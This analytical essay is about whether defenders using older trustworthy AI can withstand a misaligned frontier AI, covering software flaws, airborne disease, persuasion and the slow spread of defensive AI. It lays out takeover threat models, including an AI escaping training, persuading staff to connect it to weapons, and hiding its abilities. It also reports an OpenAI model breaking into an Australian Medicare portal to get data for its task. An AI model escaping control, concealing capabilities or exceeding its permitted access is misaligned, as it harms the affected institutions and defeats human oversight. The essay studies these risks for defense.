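Weaker models have the advantage of being cheaper to run. In UK AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. A defender could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. The extra runs help if the cheaper model occasionally succeeds by luck, but not if the task includes a step it can never do.

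According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from behind the frontier, to help defend itself during a breach by an OpenAI model. This is some evidence that a defender can get real help from an AI that is months behind. But the intruder was already inside, and defending one company against an AI that is not trying to take over the world is much easier than preventing a takeover.

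These comparisons all leave out unreleased models that companies use internally. Epoch warns that its estimate may understate the gap because leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include an unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but without a score.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how long a company has a model before releasing it. At least 25 days passed between OpenAI's first public warning about GPT-6 Astra and the model's release, and OpenAI must have had a working version for some time before it could test the model. If a misaligned AI first appears inside a company, this delay helps it, because defenders elsewhere have only released models.

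### From the gap between companies to the gap that matters

The four-to-seven-month lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones can help either side. UK AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders, since those with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before criminals have equally capable AI. That is correct if the dangerous model is an open one whose safeguards somebody has removed. If the misaligned AI is the best closed model and the defenders rely on open ones, the attacker has the lead instead.

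Company rankings cannot settle which case applies, because they measure capability but not trustworthiness. For example, four companies, A, B, C and D, might have best models that are zero, two, four and seven months behind the frontier. If A's AI is misaligned and B's is trustworthy, the attacker leads by two months. If only D's is trustworthy, the lead is seven months. If none is, defenders have no trustworthy AI to compare with the attacker's. If A's is trustworthy, the defenders are ahead, which is the situation Kokotajlo would most like. He thinks it may be acceptable for less powerful AIs to be misaligned, but not for the most powerful ones.

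A rough way to estimate the lead, then, is to start with how far the trustworthy developer would be behind the misaligned one if both ignored alignment, and add the delays that come from making AI trustworthy and from making it available:

$$L = \text{developer gap} + \text{cost of alignment} + \text{delay before release}.$$

If the three figures were, for illustration, two months, three months and one month, the lead would total six months. A ranking of internal models that left out the delay from alignment would show a gap of only two months. The time defenders then need to put the AI to use is added to the six months.

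The delay caused by alignment is the least certain part. Kokotajlo's estimate of more than three months is a judgment without a supporting calculation. Alignment may also be a net benefit for some kinds of work, because customers pay for AI that reliably does what they ask. If one company discovers an efficient method and publishes it, the others can adopt it without repeating the research.

How far a company falls behind also depends on whether alignment delays it once or slows it permanently. A company that spends three months on alignment and then continues at full speed stays three months behind, like the second car on Kokotajlo's ramp. A company that gives a fifth of its effort to alignment, and so progresses a fifth more slowly, falls 2.4 months behind in the first year and 4.8 months by the end of the second. If AI is doing the research, slower progress also means weaker research assistants,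 so the gap could grow faster. Barak's proposal to always reserve a fixed share of computing power for safety would likewise put a company further behind over time, unless every leading company adopted it.

Defenders can lag because they need time to trust an AI, even when aligning it takes no extra time and doesn't make it less capable. A cautious hospital or government may want an AI to have worked for six months without a serious incident before giving it control of anything important, in which case its defensive AI is always at least six months old. Some defenders may also choose an older model because it is too weak to deceive them successfully, but that weakness also limits what it can do against a newer model.

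To measure the lead properly, evaluators would need to know which companies' best models are trustworthy, including unreleased ones. They would also need to know when each company's models reached a given level of ability, which can be months before release. Neither is public, and a good test of trustworthiness may not exist yet.

Evaluators would have to find out how large a lead defenders can survive. They could have the newest model attack a realistic network while defenders use models that are three, six and twelve months older, and see how old the defenders' model can be before the defenders usually lose. They could repeat this with more copies of the older model, or with a month for the defenders to prepare, to see whether either makes up for a weaker AI. The results would hold only for the kind of attack tested. Defenders who could protect a network with a model a year older than the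 attacker's might need a much newer one to protect people from persuasion or disease.

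## Whether AI favors attack or defense, domain by domain

How much a lead is worth depends partly on how much defense it takes to withstand a given attack. Barak's condition for holding out, $D > kA$, expresses this ratio as a single number, $k$. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as both sides invest more. A wall along half a border does little good because an attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. AI makes this effect important because it lets both sides do much more of the same work for the same money.

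### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe work through the case of zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds $D$, each at random. The defender misses a share $(N-D)/N$ of all flaws, so the attacker can expect to hold

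$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

zero-days, as long as neither side has found everything. With an invented total of 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Attacker's expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 75% | 19 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | 19 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search software for flaws, they mostly find different ones at first, so better tools give the attacker more to use. Once each has found half of the flaws, further effort by both helps the defender, because fewer of the attacker's discoveries are unknown to the defender. An attacker who works twice as hard does better for a while. For example, if the attacker has found all 100 flaws in a program and the defender has found 50, the attacker has 50 zero-days. But extra effort gives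 the attacker nothing once the defender has found all 100.

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Treating discoveries as unrelated probably understates the defender's prospects, because two sides using similar AI will tend to find the same flaws. Ignoring new flaws may overstate them. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated discovery to favor defense decisively in the long run only if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear. They call the short-term effect ambiguous.

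The formula also treats every flaw the defender finds as harmless from then on. In practice somebody has to fix it. Let $f$ be the share of found flaws that defenders fix before an attack. If both sides find $x$ flaws, the attacker can use

$$x\left(1 - \frac{f x}{N}\right)$$

of them. This reaches its peak at $x = N/(2f)$. If defenders fix everything they find, the peak comes at half of all flaws, as in the table. If they fix half or less, the attacker's total never falls, no matter how good both sides become at finding flaws.

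Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern, with attackers gaining first and defenders later, wherever four conditions hold: an attack can succeed only by getting through at one or more points, any point the defender fully covers is safe, the defender can eventually cover every point, and some gaps remain until then.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping its missile, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce 10. Defenders could prevent this only by launching enough interceptors to block every path, but the interceptors would get in each other's way long before that. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and the manipulation of people to future work, but the same conditions are useful for assessing both.

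### Software flaws and the people who fix them

Vitalik Buterin claims that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense. If AI that finds software flaws is widely available, developers can run it on every change to their code and fix what it finds before release. He expects flaws to persist in unimportant software, where companies will prefer new features to better security, and in cases where it is hard to work out what people intended. He doesn't think either exception applies to whether an attacker can gain full control of "the thing keeping us alive".

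The second exception may matter more than he allows. Whether a contractor's account should be able to change a hospital's drug records depends on intent, and a wrong answer can give an attacker control. One flaw that Anthropic's models found in 2026 let anyone bypass the login of Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, and obtain an administrator's permissions. AI can therefore find some flaws of this sort.

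Buterin supports his claim with a falling trend in flaws per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because he took the trend from an AI-generated survey. He makes a better argument against *AI 2027*, which is that if 100 million superintelligent copies cannot produce secure code, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. This is a persuasive case that such AI could write secure code, but the world would still run old code until somebody replaced it. Buterin accepts that in the short term, an attacker who alone has a superintelligent flaw-finder will find plenty to exploit.

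From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI could both find and fix software flaws. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, 30 of them in challenges based on newly submitted changes, the setting Buterin has in mind. A patch that removed a flaw without breaking the program earned three times as many points as a demonstration that the flaw existed.

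DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing AI systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 were for Java programs. The systems patched none of the six real flaws they found in C, a language in which memory-handling mistakes are common.

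These totals combine seven systems, so a defender running only one would have done worse. The organizers also modeled most of the planted flaws on older flaws. Still, the systems patched 80 percent of the planted flaws they found, using 2025 models. If that rate held everywhere, the attacker's advantage would grow until each side had found about 62 percent of all flaws, and then shrink.

Repairs outside the competition have been much slower. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their own software and open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with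 an older model. Anthropic concluded that progress now depends on how quickly people can check, report and patch flaws, rather than how quickly they can find them.

According to Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087, some without an outside review, to the volunteers and companies that maintain the programs. The maintainers had fixed 629 of those reported, or 12 percent.

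In the earlier example, each side finds 90 of 100 flaws and defenders fix all of theirs, which leaves the attacker 9 to use. If defenders fix only 12 percent of theirs, the attacker can use about 80. The share fixed will rise as maintainers work through the reports, many of which are recent, and Anthropic's count may miss some fixes. But the list of possible flaws is growing too. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 possible flaws and 421 fixes on the same dashboard about two months earlier. Over those two months, Anthropic's models added nearly 57 possible flaws for every fix.

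The delay seems to come mostly from people. A serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds takes two weeks to patch on average, compared with 45 minutes in DARPA's competition, although the flaws differ. Anthropic says maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked the company to slow down. Companies repairing their own code were faster. Customers used Anthropic's publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

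Some of the backlog is less alarming than the totals suggest. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a set of findings as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious. Of five findings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only one was a security flaw. He also noticed that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixes, while its dashboard showed 421. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, had criticized Anthropic in June for asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details behind them.

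*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), by an independent economist, uses public records to compare 13 large American organizations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that could not use it. The organizations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the launch. Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they were disclosed.

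This is the best evidence so far that frontier AI can help defenders more than attackers, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The exploited share fell because the organizations disclosed many more flaws that nobody had attacked. Defenders are still far from having found nearly every flaw, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives roughly this result when defenders have found only a small part of the total. For example, if an attacker finds 10 of 100 flaws and the defender goes from finding 10 to finding 25, the attacker's expected number of zero-days falls only from 9 to 7.5.

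Mosk also found that independent researchers shifted to looking for flaws in other companies' code. Those who had worked only on the 13 organizations' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. This spreads some of the benefit to companies without the model. But attackers could also shift to these companies' software, whose makers have weaker tools.

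Faster patching would not be enough by itself. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the number of attackers pursuing each unpatched flaw can grow over time. In the model, once patching is fast enough, defenders are limited by how quickly they find flaws. The results depend on how quickly attackers multiply, which is hard to know for an AI that can copy itself.

Buterin's end state is plausible for software that its owners control and are willing to rewrite. The risk of takeover is higher before then, because AI has already made flaws easy to find, but people have not yet fixed most of them, and users take even longer to install the fixes. A list of unfixed flaws would also help an attacker. Anthropic publishes only coded entries for flaws that are still secret, but a misaligned AI working inside a company that keeps such a list might be able to read all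 of it.

### Airborne disease and an 18-fold reduction

Buterin answers the biological attack in *AI 2027*, whose diseases spread silently before the AI triggers them, with an estimate of how much people could reduce the spread of airborne disease. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it by 3, and that strengthening the immune defenses of the nose and lungs could cut it by 1.5. If these effects multiply,

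$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18.$$

He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says that this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. A disease dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, by the usual estimates. Dividing these numbers by Buterin's reductions gives:

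| Reduction in transmission | New infections per case, starting from 12 | Starting from 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18-fold | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |

So his claim about measles holds near the top of his range but fails at the bottom. With an 18-fold reduction in spread, an outbreak of measles at its most contagious neither grows nor shrinks. Most airborne diseases spread much less easily than measles. For a disease where each person infects four others, the second and third measures would be enough without cleaner air. However, an attacker would choose or design a disease that spreads easily.

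It would also try to eliminate the 3-fold reduction from testing and isolation. People can isolate only if a test detects the infection, and the usual PCR test works by copying known genetic sequences. Buterin therefore wants environmental sensors that can read unfamiliar sequences. If these missed a new virus, the reduction would be only 6-fold, and each case of a disease as contagious as measles would still infect two or three people. If they detected the virus, they would keep it from spreading unnoticed as well as reduce transmission.

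The estimate also depends on nearly complete coverage. Suppose the other two measures work perfectly and cut transmission by a factor of 4.5, but the further factor of 4 applies only in places with filters, ventilation or germ-killing ultraviolet lamps. Those places would have to account for more than 83 percent of transmission to stop a disease with a reproduction number of 12, and all of it at 18. Equipping offices and schools would not be enough if people then infected their families at home.

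Buterin does not estimate the cost. To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose the world has a billion rooms to equip, each costs $300, and a crew can equip ten a day. Equipping them all would cost $300 billion and take 200,000 crews 500 working days. Governments could perhaps still pay for it over a decade or more if each room cost ten times as much. But if each room took ten times as long, the same crews would need about 20 years, and money could not make up for a slow start after an attack began. Robots would speed up installation, but defenders would have to own them before the attacker did.

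Air filters fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions better than one might expect. An attacker could design far more viruses than defenders could prepare for individually, but filters remove particles regardless of which virus they carry. But they would cover only one route of attack. Buterin says his biological argument does not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. He thinks neither could produce the sudden, complete victory in the scenario.

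*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates biology as strongly favoring offense today, more so than cybersecurity, but calls its ratings speculative. Barten and Martin think AI could speed up the detection of pathogens and the design of countermeasures, including vaccines that spread from person to person, though they doubt whether the public and the law would accept such vaccines. Their rating is compatible with Buterin's optimism because he describes defenses that people could build, and very few buildings have them now.

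### Persuasion and the people who hold the keys

A persuasive AI could win by convincing people that they need no defenses, or that anyone who builds them is a criminal. Buterin proposes that people get their information from more varied sources, so that no single system can reach everyone. He thinks this is already happening as users leave the largest social networks. He also proposes personal AI that warns its user about manipulation. He points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone, and to tools that check web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. Demand for protection from scams could give companies a commercial reason to improve these tools.

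These are early pilots, and a scam is easier to defend against than a superhuman persuader. An app can compare a web address with a list of fraudulent ones. It has much less evidence to use if a persuader tells an official only carefully selected truths and spends a year becoming the official's most useful adviser. The official may also ignore the warning. Unlike a repaired software flaw, which stays repaired until somebody changes the code, a person who resists one argument can later accept a better one. It is therefore doubtful that defenders could ever cover every point, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern requires.

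Defenders can instead reduce the harm that one persuaded person can do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 people can each give an AI access to a critical system, and that the AI has an independent 2 percent chance of persuading each of them. It then has about a 64 percent chance of persuading at least one.

| Arrangement | AI's chance of getting access |
|---|---|
| One person can grant access | 64% |
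| One person can, but a personal AI halves each chance | 39% |
| Any two people must agree | 26% |
| Any two must agree, and a personal AI halves each chance | 9% |

In this example, requiring a second person helps more than giving everyone an AI adviser, and it needs no AI. The results would be worse if an argument that convinced one employee also convinced the others, which seems likely among colleagues who talk or use the same assistant. Buterin's case for variety applies to the advisers too. If all 50 people rely on one company's AI, an attacker who compromises it can influence all of them.

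Barten and Martin consider it unclear whether AI favors attack or defense in persuading individuals and in large-scale propaganda. They think this depends partly on whether AI can overcome strong convictions and whether defensive AI can reliably counter manipulation. An AI that wants to take over may not need to change strong convictions, because it might only have to persuade a busy administrator to approve a request that looks routine.

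### Does defensive AI need the attacker's abilities?

If defenders need AI that can do whatever the attacker's AI can do, they will always be in danger from an attacker with a lead. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that to protect humanity indefinitely without harming its potential, aligned AI would need, broadly speaking, all the capabilities of the misaligned AI it defends against. It might need them at a higher or lower level, and it might need others as well. The essay concludes that people cannot defend against strong AI by building weak AI, though it calls its argument undeveloped and says the thesis may be too strong.

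The main reason it gives is that both sides need the same understanding of the world. A burglar and a locksmith both have to know how locks work, and hackers and security specialists can change sides because their knowledge is the same. Both sides also have to search for weaknesses. Even in a very unequal conflict, some encounters are between similar opponents, so a large army fighting guerrillas still needs soldiers who can win a gunfight.

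The essay also gives the best objection. An attacker needs only one weakness, so a defender has to rule out all of them, but not necessarily one at a time. Programmers can use mathematical proof to exclude a whole category of flaws without knowing any particular flaw in it, which takes different skills from hacking.

The thesis fits the search for software flaws well. Mythos Preview finds flaws for defenders but can also write working attacks that exploit them, and a weaker model will miss some of the flaws it finds. Still, defenders can partly make up for a weaker model by organizing the work well. In DARPA's final, Trail of Bits came second with a system that avoided the most expensive reasoning models. The system divided the work into well-defined steps and used language models only where older tools fell short, as Zhang and colleagues explain. People had planted the flaws it found, so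 the result is weaker evidence about the hardest flaws.

In biology, some defenses require much of the attacker's knowledge and others don't. An AI designing a treatment for a new virus needs much of the knowledge that went into designing the virus, but installing a filter requires none of it, not even knowing which virus is coming. In persuasion, an adviser has to recognize techniques that may be subtler than any it could invent, but a rule that two people must approve a request doesn't depend on recognizing them.

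Defenders with weaker AI should therefore favor barriers that work against whole categories of attack. They may still need very capable AI to design the barriers and look for ways around them, but they can do that work before an attack, take their time checking it, and keep using the barriers after the attacker's AI has surpassed theirs. Such barriers also avoid the risk that protector robots could themselves be misaligned.

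### Is one undefended domain enough?

Defenders often combine several imperfect layers, hoping one will catch what another misses. Barten and Martin warn in their "single domain theorem" that the whole defense fails if offense can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This is true almost by definition, but people dispute whether any one domain is sufficient.

Barten and Martin give the example of an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire again. This sequence is short, but it requires both hacking and persuasion. A secure training environment could stop it, and so could a rule that connecting new software to the weapon requires at least two people.

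A small extension of the takeover threshold $T(s)$ makes the question more precise. Let $T_d$ be the capability an AI needs to succeed in domain $d$. A route to takeover is only as easy as its hardest step, and the AI will take the easiest route available, so

$$T = \min_{\text{routes}} \ \max_{d \,\in\, \text{route}} T_d.$$

Suppose, on an invented scale, that releasing a devastating disease requires a capability of 90, persuading the necessary officials 120, running the economy with robots after most people are dead 140, and taking over the world's computers 150. A route that combines disease and robots has a threshold of 140, and one that combines persuasion and computers has a threshold of 150, so the overall threshold is the lower of the two, 140. Raising the disease threshold from 90 to 130 would save many lives if somebody released a virus, but it would not make takeover harder, because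 running the economy with robots would still require 140.

If an AI could instead win by threatening to release the disease, without needing to run anything afterward, the threshold would be 90 and protection against disease would matter most. Buterin and his critics could therefore agree about filters and still disagree about takeover. Governments might refuse to surrender, or give in on some demands and keep control of the rest.

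The domains also affect each other, which Buterin accounts for in his preconditions for biological defense. A software weakness could disable the sensors that detect a new virus, reducing the 18-fold protection to 6-fold. Air filters that run without a network connection would keep working.

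## The slow spread of defensive AI

Air filters and repaired software protect only the places that have them. An AI that can find flaws in a water utility's control software does not make the utility safer until someone lets the utility use it or uses it on the utility's behalf and staff there act on what it finds. The time these steps take is the diffusion lag. The steps are slow for different reasons, and a more capable AI shortens only some of them.

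### Where the time goes

Defenders first need access to a capable model. If the model can also break into computers, its developer may hold it back while deciding which customers to trust, and some customers never qualify. Those that do have to find the money and sign a contract, and a public body may have to wait for next year's budget.

A defender that has obtained an AI still has to connect it to the systems that need protection. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out that a cyber defense might need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act in real time without human oversight. Protecting people from manipulation may mean monitoring their private messages. Governments may have to authorize such uses explicitly, and they have good reasons not to rush.

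Defenders must then repair the flaws they find. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, OpenAI also considers this harder than finding them. A utility may have to test each repair on spare equipment and wait for a planned shutdown to install it. It also needs staff who can do this work, and training them takes time even if the utility has plenty of money.

Here is how the delays might add up for one water utility, with invented numbers:

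| Stage | Months now | Months if AI writes and tests repairs ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access to the AI | 3 | 3 |
| Finding the money and signing a contract | 6 | 6 |
| Connecting the AI to the utility's systems | 4 | 4 |
| Writing and testing repairs | 2 | 0.2 |
| Waiting for a shutdown to install them | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 16.2 |

The utility trains its staff while it waits for the contract, so training adds no time to the total. A tenfold improvement in the AI saves less than two months. A government that signed one contract for all its utilities could save each of them most of the six months in the second row without improving the AI.

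Some protection can reach users without most of these stages. If Google repairs a flaw in its browser, the repair reaches users who have never bought defensive AI and may not know it exists. But a utility's control software may be old, and the utility may have altered it so much that nobody else can safely repair it.

### Who had the restricted models first

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. According to Nolan (2026), the company had been concerned that Claude Mythos Preview would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. A draft of Anthropic's announcement had leaked earlier, and Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning about a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

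Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All are American. One is a bank, and none is a hospital, a water utility or a power company. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

This was a reasonable way to start, because Apple and Microsoft can send repairs to a great many people who don't have the model. It did much less for organizations whose weak points are in systems they run themselves. Eight weeks later, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations, for a total of roughly 200. The Chinese firms in Mosk's comparison could not use the model at any price.

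OpenAI's program for defenders, Daybreak, has several levels of access. CyberScoop reported in May that OpenAI thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But OpenAI reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most capable cybersecurity model at the time, for specialized work under controlled conditions, so it was still deciding who could use that model for defense. Such decisions are hard to avoid when the same model can write attacks.

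In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers for approved defenders. According to Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*, Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for security work, and Red offers specialized models for riskier research, such as developing working attacks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that OpenAI also announced partnerships with 16 large security vendors. The partnerships may shorten the lag more than the new tiers do, because vendors can use the model for their existing customers, who don't need a new contract or their own AI specialists.

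OpenAI acknowledged that too many defenders still lacked access to frontier models. In September it committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support, with priority for defenders with few resources (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). If 100,000 organizations shared this equally, each would get $10,000, which might pay for a thorough search for flaws but not for an employee to fix them. OpenAI aims for defenders to use the support within six months, but the utility in the table would still be waiting for its contract by then.

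### Eighty-eight days at the Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows how long information about a single flaw can take to reach the people who have to fix it. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble getting the data, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

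Australia's government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
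| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw is real | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it | 92 |

The model had found a way to run commands on the server through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. It read internal files and created a small test file. The portal holds only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

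Nobody noticed the breach of the Australian health portal while it was happening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI discovered it only because the Hugging Face breach had prompted a review of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. The review also found activity involving three other Australian government bodies.

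OpenAI then took about four more weeks to tell the agency, using an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They took four more days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw. That is fairly quick for a large agency dealing with an unexpected email, but an AI trying to spread could do a lot in four days.

OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reported that by the end of September OpenAI was saying the model had accessed credentials. An agency that relied on the first message might have left compromised passwords in use. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had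 learned it was better to inform people even with partial information. That seems right, as long as recipients treat the information as incomplete.

OpenAI has promised to notify affected organizations immediately in future. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and adding monitoring while it trains new models. These changes would remove much of the 83-day delay, but only for breaches by OpenAI's own models that its monitoring catches.

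Kwon also called the breaches "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If he is right, an older model or a competent human tester could probably have found the flaw before June. The agency's problem would then have been that nobody had looked hard enough, which access to the newest AI would not have solved by itself.

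### Time to prepare for misuse

Slow defenders can still be ready in time if attackers are slower. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". Her argument concerns criminals and terrorists who cannot build frontier models. Once a leading company's model shows a dangerous capability, everyone else knows what they will soon be able to do and has a limited time to prepare.

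The buffer exists because the cost of reproducing a capability falls. Pilz and colleagues write the performance $p$ that an investment of $i$ dollars in computing power can buy as

$$p = f_c(i),$$

where $f_c$ improves over time as hardware gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient. The improvement lets people with less money reach a given level of performance, and it lets the biggest spenders reach a higher level than before. So dangerous capabilities tend to appear first at the companies that spend most, and reach others later. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5.

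That is a halving about every six months. If the cost of a capability halves every $h$ months, starts at $c_0$ dollars and has to fall to an attacker's budget of $c_1$, the attacker needs to wait

$$B = h \log_2 \frac{c_0}{c_1}$$

months. With $h = 6$, a capability that first costs $100 million to train comes within reach of an attacker with $10 million after 20 months, and of one with $1 million after about 40. Language models may get cheaper at a different rate from image classifiers, so these figures are only a rough guide.

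Attackers usually don't have to train their own models, though. They can download open-weight models, which were only about four to seven months behind the best closed models in 2026. If someone steals or publishes a frontier model's weights, that lag disappears the same day.

Suppose a defender has a diffusion lag of $G$ months, counted from the time the capability first appears. The defender is then exposed for

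$$\max(0,\; G - B)$$

months. With a buffer of six months, a software company that repairs its products in two is never exposed, while the utility with the 18-month lag is exposed for a year.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the release of open models for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities so that people can start preparing before models have them. She opposes trying to indefinitely prevent such models from spreading. The computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, and a capability that requires a world-class cluster often needs only a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Authorities would therefore have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success.

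Defenders can make some preparations without AI, and so without waiting for a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to approve their access. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts preparations by the point at which they interrupt the harm. For an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, governments could agree to track down and prosecute attackers, which would deter some of them. Grid operators could patch the flaws the attackers would use. Hospitals could install backup power, and cities could rehearse restarting the grid, so that fewer people die if the attack succeeds.

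People may still not use the time well. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood. Toner worries that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is also pessimistic about our chances if several such threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

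### A frontier system that is itself the threat

Toner says that her argument does not cover AI takeover. The buffer depends on the attacker being behind the frontier, which a misaligned frontier system is not. If that system leads the best trustworthy AI by $L$ months, the buffer is effectively $-L$. A defender with a diffusion lag of $G$, now counted from when trustworthy AI reaches the capability, is therefore exposed for $G + L$ months. With a six-month lead, the utility is exposed to the misaligned AI for 24 months, compared with 12 months for criminals.

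The Medicare breach was a small example of this. The intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model, so Services Australia could not have bought it beforehand to test the portal.

Pilz and colleagues add that advanced AI may be hard to use for defense if it is hard to control, so people may have to make do with an older model.

There may still be some time to prepare if a company recognizes that its new model is uncontrollable and decides not to deploy it. Pilz and colleagues treat this mainly as a warning, because falling costs would eventually let someone less careful build a similar model. But until then, everyone would know what is coming and could prepare for it, though without the newest AI.

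Takeover may also require several capabilities that AI develops at different times. For example, if an AI could hack most critical systems in 2026 but couldn't run an economy without people until 2031, defenders would have five years to repair software before hacking could be part of a complete takeover. They would lose this time if the AI could take over through threats alone, or if it hid some of its abilities and misled them into thinking the later date was further away than it was.

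The time left to deploy defenses matters more for takeover than for misuse, because people can recover from most criminal attacks, for example by running a hospital on its generator and restarting the grid. A takeover is lasting by definition, so defenders could not repair the damage afterward. Bernardi and colleagues suggest responses to a gradual loss of control, such as government agencies that remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, but these work only while the agencies still have the power to remove them.

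### Average protection and the weakest party

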